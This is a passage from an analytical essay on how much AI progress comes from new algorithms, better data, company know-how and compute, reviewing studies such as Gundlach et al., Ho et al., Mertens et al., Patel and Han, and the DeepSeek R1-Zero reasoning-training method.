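The total has also changed between versions of the paper. Commentary from 2026 often quotes a gain of more than 20,000-fold, which comes from an early version that extrapolated to about 10^23 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues' abstract for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, gives 6,930-fold. The current text gives 3,360-fold and leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. The difference in slope has held in every version, so it is more reliable than the total.

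The test may also have been slightly unfair to LSTMs. Hundreds of researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs, so better settings might give the LSTM a steeper curve. Gundlach and colleagues mention a precedent in which researchers long believed that SGD was inherently worse than Adam for training Transformers, until Srećković and colleagues showed in 2025 that the right settings nearly closed the gap. On the other hand, the experiments may understate the Transformer's advantage, because they all used passages of only 128 tokens and the advantage is probably bigger on long texts.

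They ran no experiments on data, which may explain part of the missing factor of 6.5. They also stopped at 2023, before reinforcement learning on checkable answers became central. Ho and colleagues' estimate also leaves out this kind of training, since it covers only pretraining. For the years since, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that methods shared by all developers account for less than a third of the rise in MMLU scores from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5.

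*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from the research nonprofit Forethought, argues that Gundlach and colleagues' paper may even understate scale-dependence. The paper gave the mixture of experts a constant gain of 2. Forethought cites two later scaling studies, one that found a gain of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and another that found a gain of 20 at 10^20 FLOP, and in both the gain kept growing with compute. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, but if either is right that it grows with compute, then one of the few sizeable gains thought to be constant also depends on scale.

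Another set of small experiments gives partial support. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sorted well-known methods into those that help at every scale and those that mainly help at large scale. They then trained copies of a small GPT-2-style model with about 50 million and about 110 million parameters, adding one method at a time:

| Method | Expected to help | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
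|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | at large scale | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | at large scale | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalisation | at every scale | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | at every scale | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last two plus FlashAttention | at every scale | 3.48 | 1.80 |

A gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient. Sparse attention, which links each token to only some of the earlier ones, nearly doubled the compute needed in the small model but increased it only slightly in the larger one. That fits the prediction, although neither of the methods expected to help at large scale was yet useful at 110 million parameters.

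In the bottom three rows, some methods helped at both model sizes tested, and Sanderson and colleagues regard this as confirmation that some methods help at every scale. But the combined gain fell by about half when the model roughly doubled in size, and if that continued, a large model would gain almost nothing. Two sizes are too few to tell a trend from noise, and because every run had the same number of steps, the larger model was also further from the end of its training. The experiment is better evidence that gains change with scale than that any of them stay constant.

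Estimates for a single method also vary a lot. For rotary encoding, Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 1.44, Sanderson and colleagues calculated 1.7 from published results, and an earlier test by Biderman and colleagues found 1.1 to 1.3. For the Transformer, Ho and colleagues got 7.2, Sanderson and colleagues got 20 to 50 from the translation results in the original 2017 paper, and Gundlach and colleagues got 352. If the Transformer's gain grows with compute, much of that spread is to be expected, because the estimate of 352 applies to a far larger compute budget than the translation results do.

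### Estimates of the yearly rate

A second problem with observational studies is selection bias. Ho and colleagues assumed that all developers had equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that some developers have better methods than others, and that developers probably decide how much data and compute to use after small experiments show them how good their methods are.

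This can bias the estimate in either direction. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes some of the methods' effect to data and underestimates progress in methods. If developers with better methods can beat competitors with less data, and therefore use less, the fit overestimates that progress. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. A correlation of 0.5 between methods and data produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93%.

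Some evidence suggests that the real error makes progress look too fast. The exponent that links loss to the amount of data is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, where the method stays fixed, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. Since the estimated rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by that exponent, Whitfill tentatively concludes that the rate is about nine times too high. If so, an improvement in data efficiency that seemed to take eight months would take six years. Whitfill does not put much weight on this, because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues had attributed the discrepancy to the scale of the models in their data.

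Whitfill recommends experiments because an experimenter can hold the method fixed while changing the compute. Gundlach and colleagues did this, but their budget limited them to tiny models. So the available evidence consists of observations of large models, where the effects of several causes are hard to separate, and controlled experiments on models too small for practical use.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, is more sceptical in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He thinks that the Transformer, with well-chosen settings, was a very important idea, and that all other changes to the core learning method since 2018 add up to an improvement of less than a factor of 10, or about 30% a year. Relying on Gundlach and colleagues, he argues that the eight-month figure mostly reflects how Ho and colleagues measured progress. If developers had switched to Transformers in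 2018 and then only enlarged them, this measure would have counted the Transformers' growing advantage over LSTMs as steady progress in methods.

Byrnes's 30% leaves out much of what other people count. He counts better data, methods for handling long texts, reinforcement learning, and making programs run well on particular chips separately. He checked his account against nanochat, a small model that Andrej Karpathy trained for $73 to match GPT-2, which cost OpenAI about $43,000 to train. Byrnes guesses that the 600-fold saving combines a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from better use of the chips, and 8 from better data. These factors multiply to 600, but he chose them to fit, and he says he has never trained a language model.

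These studies count a good deal of engineering as "compute". Suppose a company keeps its chips busy 60% of the time, then buys more chips, and the traffic between them cuts this to 40%. Its engineers work for months to get back to 60%. In the accounts, the company's compute has grown and its methods haven't improved. According to figures collected by a commenter on Byrnes's essay, large training runs mostly achieved between 30% and 55% of theoretical chip speed from 2019 to 2025, while the number of chips per run grew enormously. Byrnes suspects that Dario Amodei's estimate of about fourfold progress a year in 2025 counts some of this work twice, as both better methods and more compute.

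Commenters objected that Byrnes relied too heavily on a paper that tested about half a dozen components, when recent models use dozens of newer ones. A coauthor of the paper replied that it covered only the period up to 2023 and that the later methods were important. Another commenter noted that Ho and colleagues had data on models of many sizes from each year after 2018, so a fit should in principle have found no progress if newer models were no better than older ones trained with the same compute. This objection is reasonable, but the commenter conceded that date and compute are so strongly correlated in the data that the results are very noisy.

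Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 estimate, reassessed the evidence in February 2026 in an Epoch AI newsletter, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He called Whitfill's critique potentially devastating for his own paper and accepted that most earlier estimates had missed scale-dependence. One of them was *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which makes scores from many benchmarks comparable. It acknowledges that gains might depend on scale but lacks the data to test this.

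Even so, Ho raised his estimate. His best guess is that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. This covers more than the 2024 estimate did, because it includes post-training, and it concerns what models can do, where the older figure concerned how well they predict text. (Both figures include gains from better data.)

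Ho's reasons are mostly indirect. Several approaches point to rapid progress, though the individual estimates run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year and some are absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched it with about a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, that is a fivefold gain a month, or more than 200-million-fold a year. A better comparison is between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model that OpenAI trained about five years later with similar compute. The newer model does far better on MMLU, and Ho calculates a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

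Ho has doubts about his own figure. A tenfold gain each year would imply a millionfold gain over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a model from late 2024, and the two models' designs don't differ enough to make that believable. He thinks better data and scale-dependent methods each explain part of the estimated gain. Scale-dependence can't explain all of it, since models kept improving during 2025 without much growth in training compute.

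The 30% and tenfold figures measure different things. Byrnes counts only changes to the core learning method, while Ho counts everything that lets a model do more with the same training compute. The 30% figure is better supported for what it covers, because some of it comes from controlled experiments. The tenfold figure covers much more of what developers do, but Ho himself calls the evidence for it shoddy.

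### A few ideas with large effects

Both sides of the argument about engineering can use Gundlach and colleagues' result. Someone who thinks progress came mainly from scale can point out that only two changes to pretraining methods mattered much in eleven years, and one of those corrected how developers split their budgets. Most of the other published improvements saved less than a third of the compute. The Transformer itself cut the compute needed by less than a factor of ten at the size of the experiments. It became more than a hundred times as valuable by 2023 because companies bought more chips.

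The same curves can support the view that ideas decide what is possible. Extended to Grok 4's budget of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, they imply that an LSTM would need more than 40,000 times as much compute to match a Transformer. This extrapolates even further than the paper does, so the exact number isn't very reliable. But even if it is a thousand times too high, nobody could pay for that much compute, so the Transformer easily meets the working definition of a new idea.

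Both views are right, since the gain came from the idea and the compute together. It is less accurate to say that progress came from a steady stream of small improvements. In pretraining, at least up to 2023, researchers spent long periods refining what they had, and changes that made a big difference were very rare. An average rate of progress therefore describes this history poorly. It is even less useful for predicting the future, which depends on whether someone finds another method whose performance improves faster with more compute.

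Because the gains from better methods grow with scale, the same published idea is worth far more to a large company than to a university group. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better methods may have brought only a 20-fold gain. Moore's law, the rule that chips double in capacity every two years, gives a 32-fold gain over the same period. Developers with frontier budgets gained a factor of thousands from better methods.

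It also makes good ideas harder to recognise. A method that improves faster with scale may look only slightly better in a small test, or even worse, as sparse attention did in Sanderson and colleagues' smaller model, so a researcher with a small budget would sensibly drop it. Forethought adds that such a method becomes easier to find as budgets grow. If nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by a wide margin at current scales, so noticing its advantage would take less insight. This gives the companies with the most compute an advantage in discovering methods as well as in using them.

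That advantage has limits. Gundlach and colleagues found the difference between the LSTM's curve and the Transformer's with eight old chips, because they trained models of many sizes and compared slopes instead of results at a single size. A university could test a new method the same way, but it would still need someone with more compute to check whether the slope held at a frontier budget.

The pattern may also reflect how researchers chose their problems as much as the nature of good ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods that favour large budgets because they expected their budgets to keep growing. If their compute had been fixed, they might have looked for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic groups already do to some extent.

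## How much came from better data and from company know-how

Most estimates of progress in "methods" include progress in data, because they count any improvement that extra compute can't explain as progress in methods. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of this progress comes from better data. Millidge can name only a few recent changes to algorithms that made a large difference. The main ones are mid-training and reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and both depend heavily on the dataset.

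Millidge's best example compares Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, with Qwen3, which Alibaba released in 2025. The two have almost the same design and training setup, but Qwen3 is far better. Millidge attributes this to its training data, which is larger and much closer to the tasks that people test models on. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. He compares the improvement to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over the twentieth century, and to the difference between a child tutored for an exam since birth and one who has never seen an exam. He guesses that Llama 2 would still do better on obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody tests.

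Training on a larger dataset also takes more compute, so Qwen3 had an advantage in both, and the example doesn't separate their effects. Millidge suggested a better test, which is to train an old and a new recipe on both old and new data, always with the same compute. He said he would bet heavily that the data matters more than the recipe.

The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues can't settle this, although readers of Millidge's essay tried to use them. One reader noted that, taken naively, the results allow at most a threefold gain from data in eleven years. A coauthor replied that the paper measured loss on a fixed kind of text, which has no simple relation to what a model can do. If a developer replaces forum chatter with textbooks in the training data, the model will probably do better on exams but may be no better at predicting forum chatter, so a measure based on loss could miss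 most of the benefit.

### Old and new recipes on old and new data

In *Ryan Greenblatt*, an August 2026 interview with the AI safety researcher, Patel described an experiment he was running with Jerry Han, a college student. It was much like the one Millidge wanted, and Patel and Han published the results in September.

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han picked one published recipe for building and training a model, and one public dataset. The recipes range from OpenAI's GPT-2 to OLMo-2, built by the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. They differ in details such as the optimiser, the normalisation and the way the model marks word order. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, is far larger. Its makers started with a scrape of the whole web and trained a classifier to pick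 out the pages most likely to improve a model.

Patel and Han trained combinations of these at five budgets, from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. At each budget they tried several model sizes and kept the best one. Losses on different datasets aren't comparable, so they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks.

They then calculated the compute-equivalent gain. They took the older version's score at a given budget, found the smallest budget at which the newer version matched it, and divided the first budget by the second. At 10^19 FLOP, the improvement in data from 2019 to 2025 was worth a factor of 12.0, so the newest data gave the same score with about 8 × 10^17 FLOP as the oldest data did with 10^19. The improvement in recipes was worth a factor of 3.7.

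These results are close to the factors of 8 for data and 5 for learning methods that Steven Byrnes had guessed for nanochat in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

Patel and Han say that the two gains are mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at one budget, and a simple sum of one effect for the recipe and one for the data explained 88% of the variation in scores. However, judging by their own figures, the savings in compute seem to overlap. If the savings were independent, improving both would save a factor of about 44 (12 × 3.7), but they measured a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over the six years. Gundlach and colleagues found the same kind of shortfall when they combined changes to a Transformer. Data was clearly worth more than recipes in this experiment, but the factors of 12 and 3.7 can't be read as shares of the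 total gain.

The experiment also leaves out the two largest changes that Gundlach and colleagues found, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. All the recipes are Transformers and every model is the best size for its compute budget, so neither change contributes to the 3.7. The result shows that data improved more than the details of the Transformer did after 2019, but not whether data mattered more than the Transformer itself.

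Tests on small models may also overestimate the value of good data. A small model can store little, so each useless page takes the place of something useful, while a large model has room for both. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a frontier developer who kept only the best pages would have to repeat them dozens of times. Patel and Han say this works worse than using a larger dataset of lower average quality.

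The factor of 12 could also rise with scale. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the best model at 10^19 FLOP trains on only about 6 billion tokens, so even OpenWebText was big enough. At a hundred times that budget, which is still tiny by frontier standards, the model would need about 58 billion tokens and would have to go through OpenWebText more than six times, so the oldest dataset would look even worse. Nobody has run the experiment at a size that would show whether the factor rises or falls. The factor of 3.7 is probably too low for large models, because several changes to the recipes help mainly at scale, and many of them made larger runs possible.

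How well a dataset scores also depends on the test. The Pile, which combines 22 sources, including biomedical papers, code, patents and legal opinions, did much worse on OLMES than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because the OLMES questions are in ordinary English, and patents don't help much with those. The order might well have been different on a test of programming or law. This supports Millidge's point that better data is partly data that resembles the test.

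### What companies pay for data

Patel and Han tested only pretraining data, nearly all of it free text from the web. For post-training, companies also pay people to write examples and build practice tasks. As a sign of how much this data matters, Millidge cites the revenue of two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, which he puts at around $1 billion a year each. The Stanford computer scientist Tatsunori Hashimoto agrees that the data is important, writing in the lecture slides *Back to the future* that simple algorithms with the right data achieve a lot in post-training.

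In the interview, Patel argued that an industry worth tens of billions of dollars had turned experts' judgement into training data, and that this was a big part of why models had become so good at coding. He said Google was reportedly paying nearly $2 billion for Mechanize, a start-up that builds reinforcement learning environments. Greenblatt replied that, judging by spending, compute and staff must matter far more, because companies spend perhaps 10 or 20 times as much on compute as on data. Patel answered that oil is only 1.5% of GDP, yet the economy would stop without it.

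Public figures roughly fit Greenblatt's guess. Mercor hires lawyers, doctors and other experts to write and grade training material. It took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from foundation model developers, according to *The AI "Data Factory" behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (Qiezi, 2026), a Chinese article that relays reporting by The Information. In the same six months, Anthropic alone spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026). That is about 16 times what all the developers together paid Mercor. The comparison is crude because Mercor has several large competitors and Anthropic's figure presumably includes the cost of serving customers.

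Patel and Greenblatt are partly talking about different things. Patel's oil comparison is about having no expert data at all, while Greenblatt is estimating the effect of having less. He thinks progress would have been less than 25% slower if each company had limited its spending on people who write or label individual examples to about $100 million a year. Both could easily be right, just as an economy that depends on oil could do fairly well with somewhat less of it.

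Greenblatt gives two reasons for thinking that the extra spending bought little. He says reinforcement learning environments are much better than in 2024, mainly because developers now know which ones to build and have AI systems do much of the building. He adds that Anthropic doesn't seem to have hired large numbers of mathematicians or security experts to produce data, although its models keep getting better at mathematics and hacking. He takes this as a sign that training in one area carries over to others. These are the impressions of a well-informed outsider. A company could test them by training again without the expert data, but none has published such a test.

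Some "data progress" also comes from compute. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a large one. Anson Ho of Epoch AI considers distillation, along with synthetic data, the strongest part of Millidge's case. He gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original BERT's abilities with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. But that 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT needed as a model to imitate. A company that has already trained a very large model can use it to make good training data cheaply.

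### How much companies differ

Some companies get more out of the same compute than others, and outsiders often can't tell whether data or skill explains the difference. A comment on Byrnes's essay, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, compares DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, with two families of open models from 2023, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT. On HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, Gopher matched their scores with about a tenth of the compute, even though DeepMind had sized it by the old Kaplan advice. The commenter found nothing in the Gopher paper that obviously explained this.

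Byrnes replied that the data might explain it. DeepMind had about 20 times as much book text as the Pile, which the other two groups used, and far more news. He thought better settings or unpublished tricks were also possible. Patel and Han's later result gives the data explanation some support, because models trained on the Pile did badly on the ten OLMES benchmarks, which include HellaSwag.

Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson took a statistical approach in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They collected the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. They then fitted this equation:

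log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log10(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the share of correct answers divided by the share of wrong ones, after an adjustment for guessing. It is useful because it can rise by the same amount from any starting score, whereas a model that already scores 80% cannot gain 30 percentage points. According to the equation, ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which would raise a model's score from 50% to 69%.

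The period term captures improvements that all developers shared, the developer term captures what one company's models have in common, and the remainder is what is left over for each model. Each can be converted into an equivalent amount of compute. The period effect for models released after June 2024, compared with those released before October 2023, is 0.69. A tenfold increase in compute has an effect of 0.79, so an early model would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute (10^(0.69/0.79)) to match a late one. This figure can't be turned into a meaningful yearly rate, because the effect for the period in between is just as large. Taken literally, that would mean shared methods improved before the middle of 2024 and then stopped improving.

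The developer effects are larger. Models from Nvidia and Microsoft performed as well as a typical small developer's models would have with about 61 times the compute. For DeepSeek the factor was only 2.3. The often-quoted 61-fold difference is between the best companies and small developers as a group. The largest difference between any two of the named companies is about 27-fold.

The estimates for frontier companies are hardly usable. OpenAI's factor is about 10, but a rough calculation from the published standard error gives a 95% range from 0.2 to about 550. The few OpenAI models in the sample are all large, so the regression can't easily separate the effects of the company's know-how and its compute. The same is true of Anthropic and xAI.

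Models from the same company also differ a great deal in efficiency. Among the main developers, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient in its use of compute as one at the 10th, after adjustments for company and date. That is as large as the difference between scoring 40% and 70% on the exam. Mertens and colleagues suggest experimentation, specialisation and fine-tuning as causes. Errors in the compute figures would also appear as differences in efficiency.

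They also used Shapley values, as Ho and colleagues did, to calculate how much of the variation among the 809 models each factor explains. Compute explained 32%, the developer 14% and the period about 7%. The remaining 47% was specific to individual models.

### Why compute dominates at the frontier

Know-how's share is about half of compute's when all models are compared, good and bad, but the split is different for the best models. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the performance of frontier models to compute. (The exact figures are 77% for Llama 2 70B, the best model of their first period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best of the last.) The result is very different for small models. The table shows the changes, in log-odds, between those two frontier models, and between two models that scored just over 15%, the second with about a fiftieth of the compute of the first.

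| Source of change | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's know-how | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| The individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, estimated compute grew about 5,000-fold, far more than the 7.5-fold shared gain. At the fixed score, better shared methods and company know-how contributed about equally to offsetting a reduction in compute. This contrast partly follows from how the pairs were chosen. If we look for the highest score regardless of compute, we will usually find a model that used an enormous amount, whereas the smallest model that reaches a fixed score will be one that someone made unusually efficient.

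Both columns have problems. OpenAI hasn't published a compute figure for GPT-4.5, so the one used here is an estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai. At about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, it is eight times the figure for Grok 4, the largest training run that Epoch AI lists. If GPT-4.5 used no more than Grok 4, the contribution of compute falls from 2.9 to about 2.2, and the model's own effect shrinks from −1.3 to about −0.6. Mertens and colleagues take the −1.3 to mean that GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards, but an inflated compute figure would produce the same result. When they repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose size came from that website, compute was still the main source of progress at the frontier.

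Some of what looks like Nvidia's know-how is compute that the analysis doesn't count. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and retraining what was left to imitate the original, using about 94 billion tokens. The compute figure in the analysis, 10^21.4 FLOP, matches the retraining alone and leaves out the far greater compute used to train the original model.

The estimates also depend on using one slope for models of every size. When Mertens and colleagues looked only at the larger half of the main developers' models, ten times the compute added 0.47 to the log-odds instead of 0.79. With that slope, compute explains about two thirds of the rise from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, and the shared gain becomes about 50-fold instead of 7.5-fold. This half contains only 61 models, so these figures are rough too. Compute is still the largest estimated factor, but the data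 don't support a figure as precise as "80–90%".

Like Ho and colleagues, Mertens and colleagues assumed that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If a method's advantage grows with scale, as the Transformer's does, the regression will count that growth as an effect of compute. They checked for this by letting the slope change over time. It rose from 0.64 to 0.80, but this was well within the margin of error, so scale-dependence was neither shown nor ruled out.

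The biggest weakness of this analysis is its limited coverage of reinforcement learning. The sample ends in March 2025, and Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on the compute such models use while answering. When they put the ten back, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor. Factors other than scale also mattered more in a check on difficult mathematics problems, where the shared gain was 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold, and the gap between efficient and inefficient models from the same company was 186-fold instead of 41-fold. Developers were by then working hard on mathematics, so the mathematics results are probably the better guide to what has happened since, but nobody has repeated the analysis for the models of 2026.

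### Whether data work is engineering

Data work and company know-how are each only partly engineering. If both counted entirely as engineering, then almost all the progress since the Transformer, apart from reinforcement learning, would count as engineering.

Greenblatt told Patel that the step from OpenWebText to FineWeb, a large filtered dataset from 2024, was "better described as an algorithmic improvement". Researchers ran experiments to find out which pages make a better model, then did what Greenblatt calls "schleppy labor" to filter out the rest. They didn't have to pay experts to write anything. Most people would call the experiments research and the filtering engineering, and often the same people do both in the same week.

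Under the working definition, a filter is a new idea only if extra compute could not feasibly replace it, so the answer depends on scale. A run of 10^19 FLOP takes one modern chip several hours, and anyone who can afford that can afford twelve times as much. At that size, better data only saves money, so it counts as engineering. Twelve times Grok 4's training compute would be about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, far more than anyone is known to have used for a training run. If the twelvefold saving held at Grok 4's scale, the same filters would count as a new idea. It probably doesn't hold in full, for the reasons Patel and Han give, but even a much smaller saving would be very expensive to replace with chips.

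Post-training data is more varied. Guixingren Pro's *The Fierce AI Data Companies* (2026), a Chinese article, describes how suppliers have moved from labelling pictures and text to building tasks, simulated environments and programs that check the answers. A single record of someone using software can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $450), and a full record of a piece of office work for about 10,000 yuan. Buyers have become more careful, running ablations to see whether a purchased dataset helps and blacklisting suppliers whose data turns out to be a mess.

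Testing inputs before using them is ordinary engineering, but working out how a program could check a legal argument or a medical diagnosis is much less routine. Even programming tasks are hard to get right. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, after an audit in which 59.4% of the 138 problems examined had serious faults. In training, a faulty checker would reward the model for wrong answers. A lawyer who writes the thousandth worked example of a contract review is doing production work, rather than engineering or coming up with a new idea, and the company with the most money can buy the most of this work.

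Millidge finds this last kind of work discouraging. It reminds him of the expert systems of the 1980s, for which companies paid specialists to turn their knowledge into rules for a program. If models need experts to cover every skill in such detail, he argues, they must still lack some basic ability to learn. Greenblatt's reply about carry-over between subjects applies here too, since a model that improves at tasks nobody wrote examples for is doing more than memorising what experts told it.

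Company know-how is harder still to classify, because in the regression it is only what remains after accounting for compute and date. Mertens and colleagues say it might include fine-tuning strategies, datasets, teacher models and "engineering excellence". Microsoft's factor of about 61 is probably due in large part to its Phi models, which it trained on filtered web pages and on textbook-like material written by larger models. That is data work, and Microsoft described much of it publicly. Other know-how is difficult to put in a paper. For example, Greenblatt repeated a rumour that one of Google DeepMind's training runs went unusually well because a new researcher read through the code and knew where to look for bugs. People learn that skill by working on large training runs.

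The Patel and Han experiment, by contrast, used only public know-how. A podcaster and a college student got a twelvefold gain from datasets that anyone can download, so the companies aren't the only ones who know what makes good data, at least for small-scale pretraining. Outsiders know much less about the environments that companies build or buy for reinforcement learning.

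## The case that progress still depends on new ideas

People who think progress still depends on new ideas argue that some advances could not have come from enlarging older methods, and that scaling will eventually stop improving models. Mertens and colleagues credited compute with 80–90% of the performance of the best models, which seems to leave little room for new ideas, but people who hold this view reply that such percentages are misleading.

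### Why a small share can hide a necessary idea

Suppose a company trains its first model for $100,000. It then finds a method that gets the same result with a tenth of the compute, and spends $1 million on its next model. Getting the same improvement with the old method would have taken 100 times the compute used for the first model. The new method and the extra spending each contributed a factor of ten, so on a log scale each accounts for half of the improvement.

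Now suppose the company had spent $1 billion on the second model, 10,000 times its first budget. The total improvement is a factor of 100,000, and compute accounts for 80% of it (four of the five factors of ten). The method's share has fallen from 50% to 20%, even though it is exactly as good as before and saves far more money. Without it, the same model would have cost $10 billion, so it saves $9 billion, compared with $9 million at the smaller budget.

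These percentages measure how much each factor grew, not what the company would lose without one of them. The method's share will look small whenever budgets grow faster than methods improve.

Such accounts also assume that a company can use any amount of compute it buys, but often it can do so only because somebody found a way. Normalisation is an example. If each of a network's 100 layers made the numbers passing through it 10% larger, they would end up nearly 14,000 times larger, and if each layer made them 10% smaller, they would almost vanish. Training would probably fail in either case. Normalisation prevents this, which is a large part of why developers can train deep networks at all. The 1.87-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured came only from moving the normalisation to a better place, so it does not measure the value of having normalisation in the first place.

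The mixture-of-experts design made very large models affordable. K2-Horizon's largest model took 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP to train. An ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same text, would have taken about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than many developers could have paid for.

Other ideas don't reduce the number of operations. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 methods used to pretrain two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He classified 13 of them as more efficient ways of doing mathematically equivalent calculations. FlashAttention is one, and most of the others spread a training run across many chips. At two bytes each, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes, more than four chips with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold, and training needs several times that much space. Without a way to split the work,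 a company with 10,000 chips couldn't train one very large model on them. Yet when studies measure progress in FLOP, they count everything these methods made possible as growth in compute.

This evidence shows that the ideas were necessary, but so was the compute. Someone who thinks development is mainly engineering can accept this and say that the ideas were easier to get than the compute. That is partly right, since several of these ideas had substitutes. Developers can choose among normalisation schemes that work about equally well, and among several ways of dividing a model among chips. If compute and methods multiply, doubling either one doubles the result, so a developer needs to know which is cheaper to double. The percentages don't measure that. A company with enough money can buy twice as many chips, but it can't buy a new idea like the Transformer on demand.

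### Reasoning models

Reasoning models are the best recent candidate for an advance that developers could not have reached by scaling up their existing models. These models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. According to *Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, transformed the industry*, o1 ranked in the 62nd percentile of human competitors on programming-contest problems, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, ranked in the 11th.

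OpenAI said little about how it had trained o1. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the method behind a similar model, R1, in January 2025, along with the model's parameters. For an experimental version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek started with a model that had gone through pretraining but not post-training, and had it attempt mathematics and programming problems many times each. A program scored the final result, and nobody graded the steps in between. The training software then compared each attempt with the others at the same problem:

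advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem and gets 4 right, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.58. The software makes the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable, in proportion to the advantages. Over many rounds, habits that tend to lead to right answers, such as checking a step or starting again with another approach, become more common. If all 16 attempts fail, their scores are identical and the model learns nothing from them, so the method needs a model that already succeeds occasionally.

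R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during this training, and its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. DeepSeek later reported that the training took about 101,000 chip-hours, roughly 4% of what it had used for pretraining. Pretraining for 4% longer would have made almost no difference under any scaling law.

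The finished R1 is a less clear case, because DeepSeek also used supervised fine-tuning to train it. Comparing it with the finished DeepSeek-V3 doesn't help much, since DeepSeek had trained V3 partly on the output of an earlier version of R1.

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg tried to express the gain from reasoning as an equivalent increase in pretraining compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating the benchmark scores of OpenAI's earlier models to their pretraining compute, then divided the compute at which the curve reached o1's score by GPT-4o's compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, the ratio was about 9. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value around 10. The extra training probably used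 less than 20% more compute.

Ho and Berg acknowledged that their estimate is rough. They had to guess which older model each reasoning model came from, and they had few data points for the curves. They also ignored other improvements in pretraining over the same period, which may have led them to underestimate the gain from reasoning. About a tenth of their benchmarks showed essentially no benefit.

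By the working definition, a tenfold gain might not even count as a new idea, because a pretraining run ten times the size of GPT-4o's was expensive but possible. OpenAI tried something close to it with GPT-4.5, released in February 2025 and much larger than GPT-4o. OpenAI's own figures at the time allow a comparison with o3-mini, a small reasoning model:

| Model | GPQA Diamond | 2024 AIME |
|---|---|---|
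| GPT-4o | 53.6% | 9.3% |
| GPT-4.5 | 71.4% | 36.7% |
| o3-mini | 79.7% | 87.3% |

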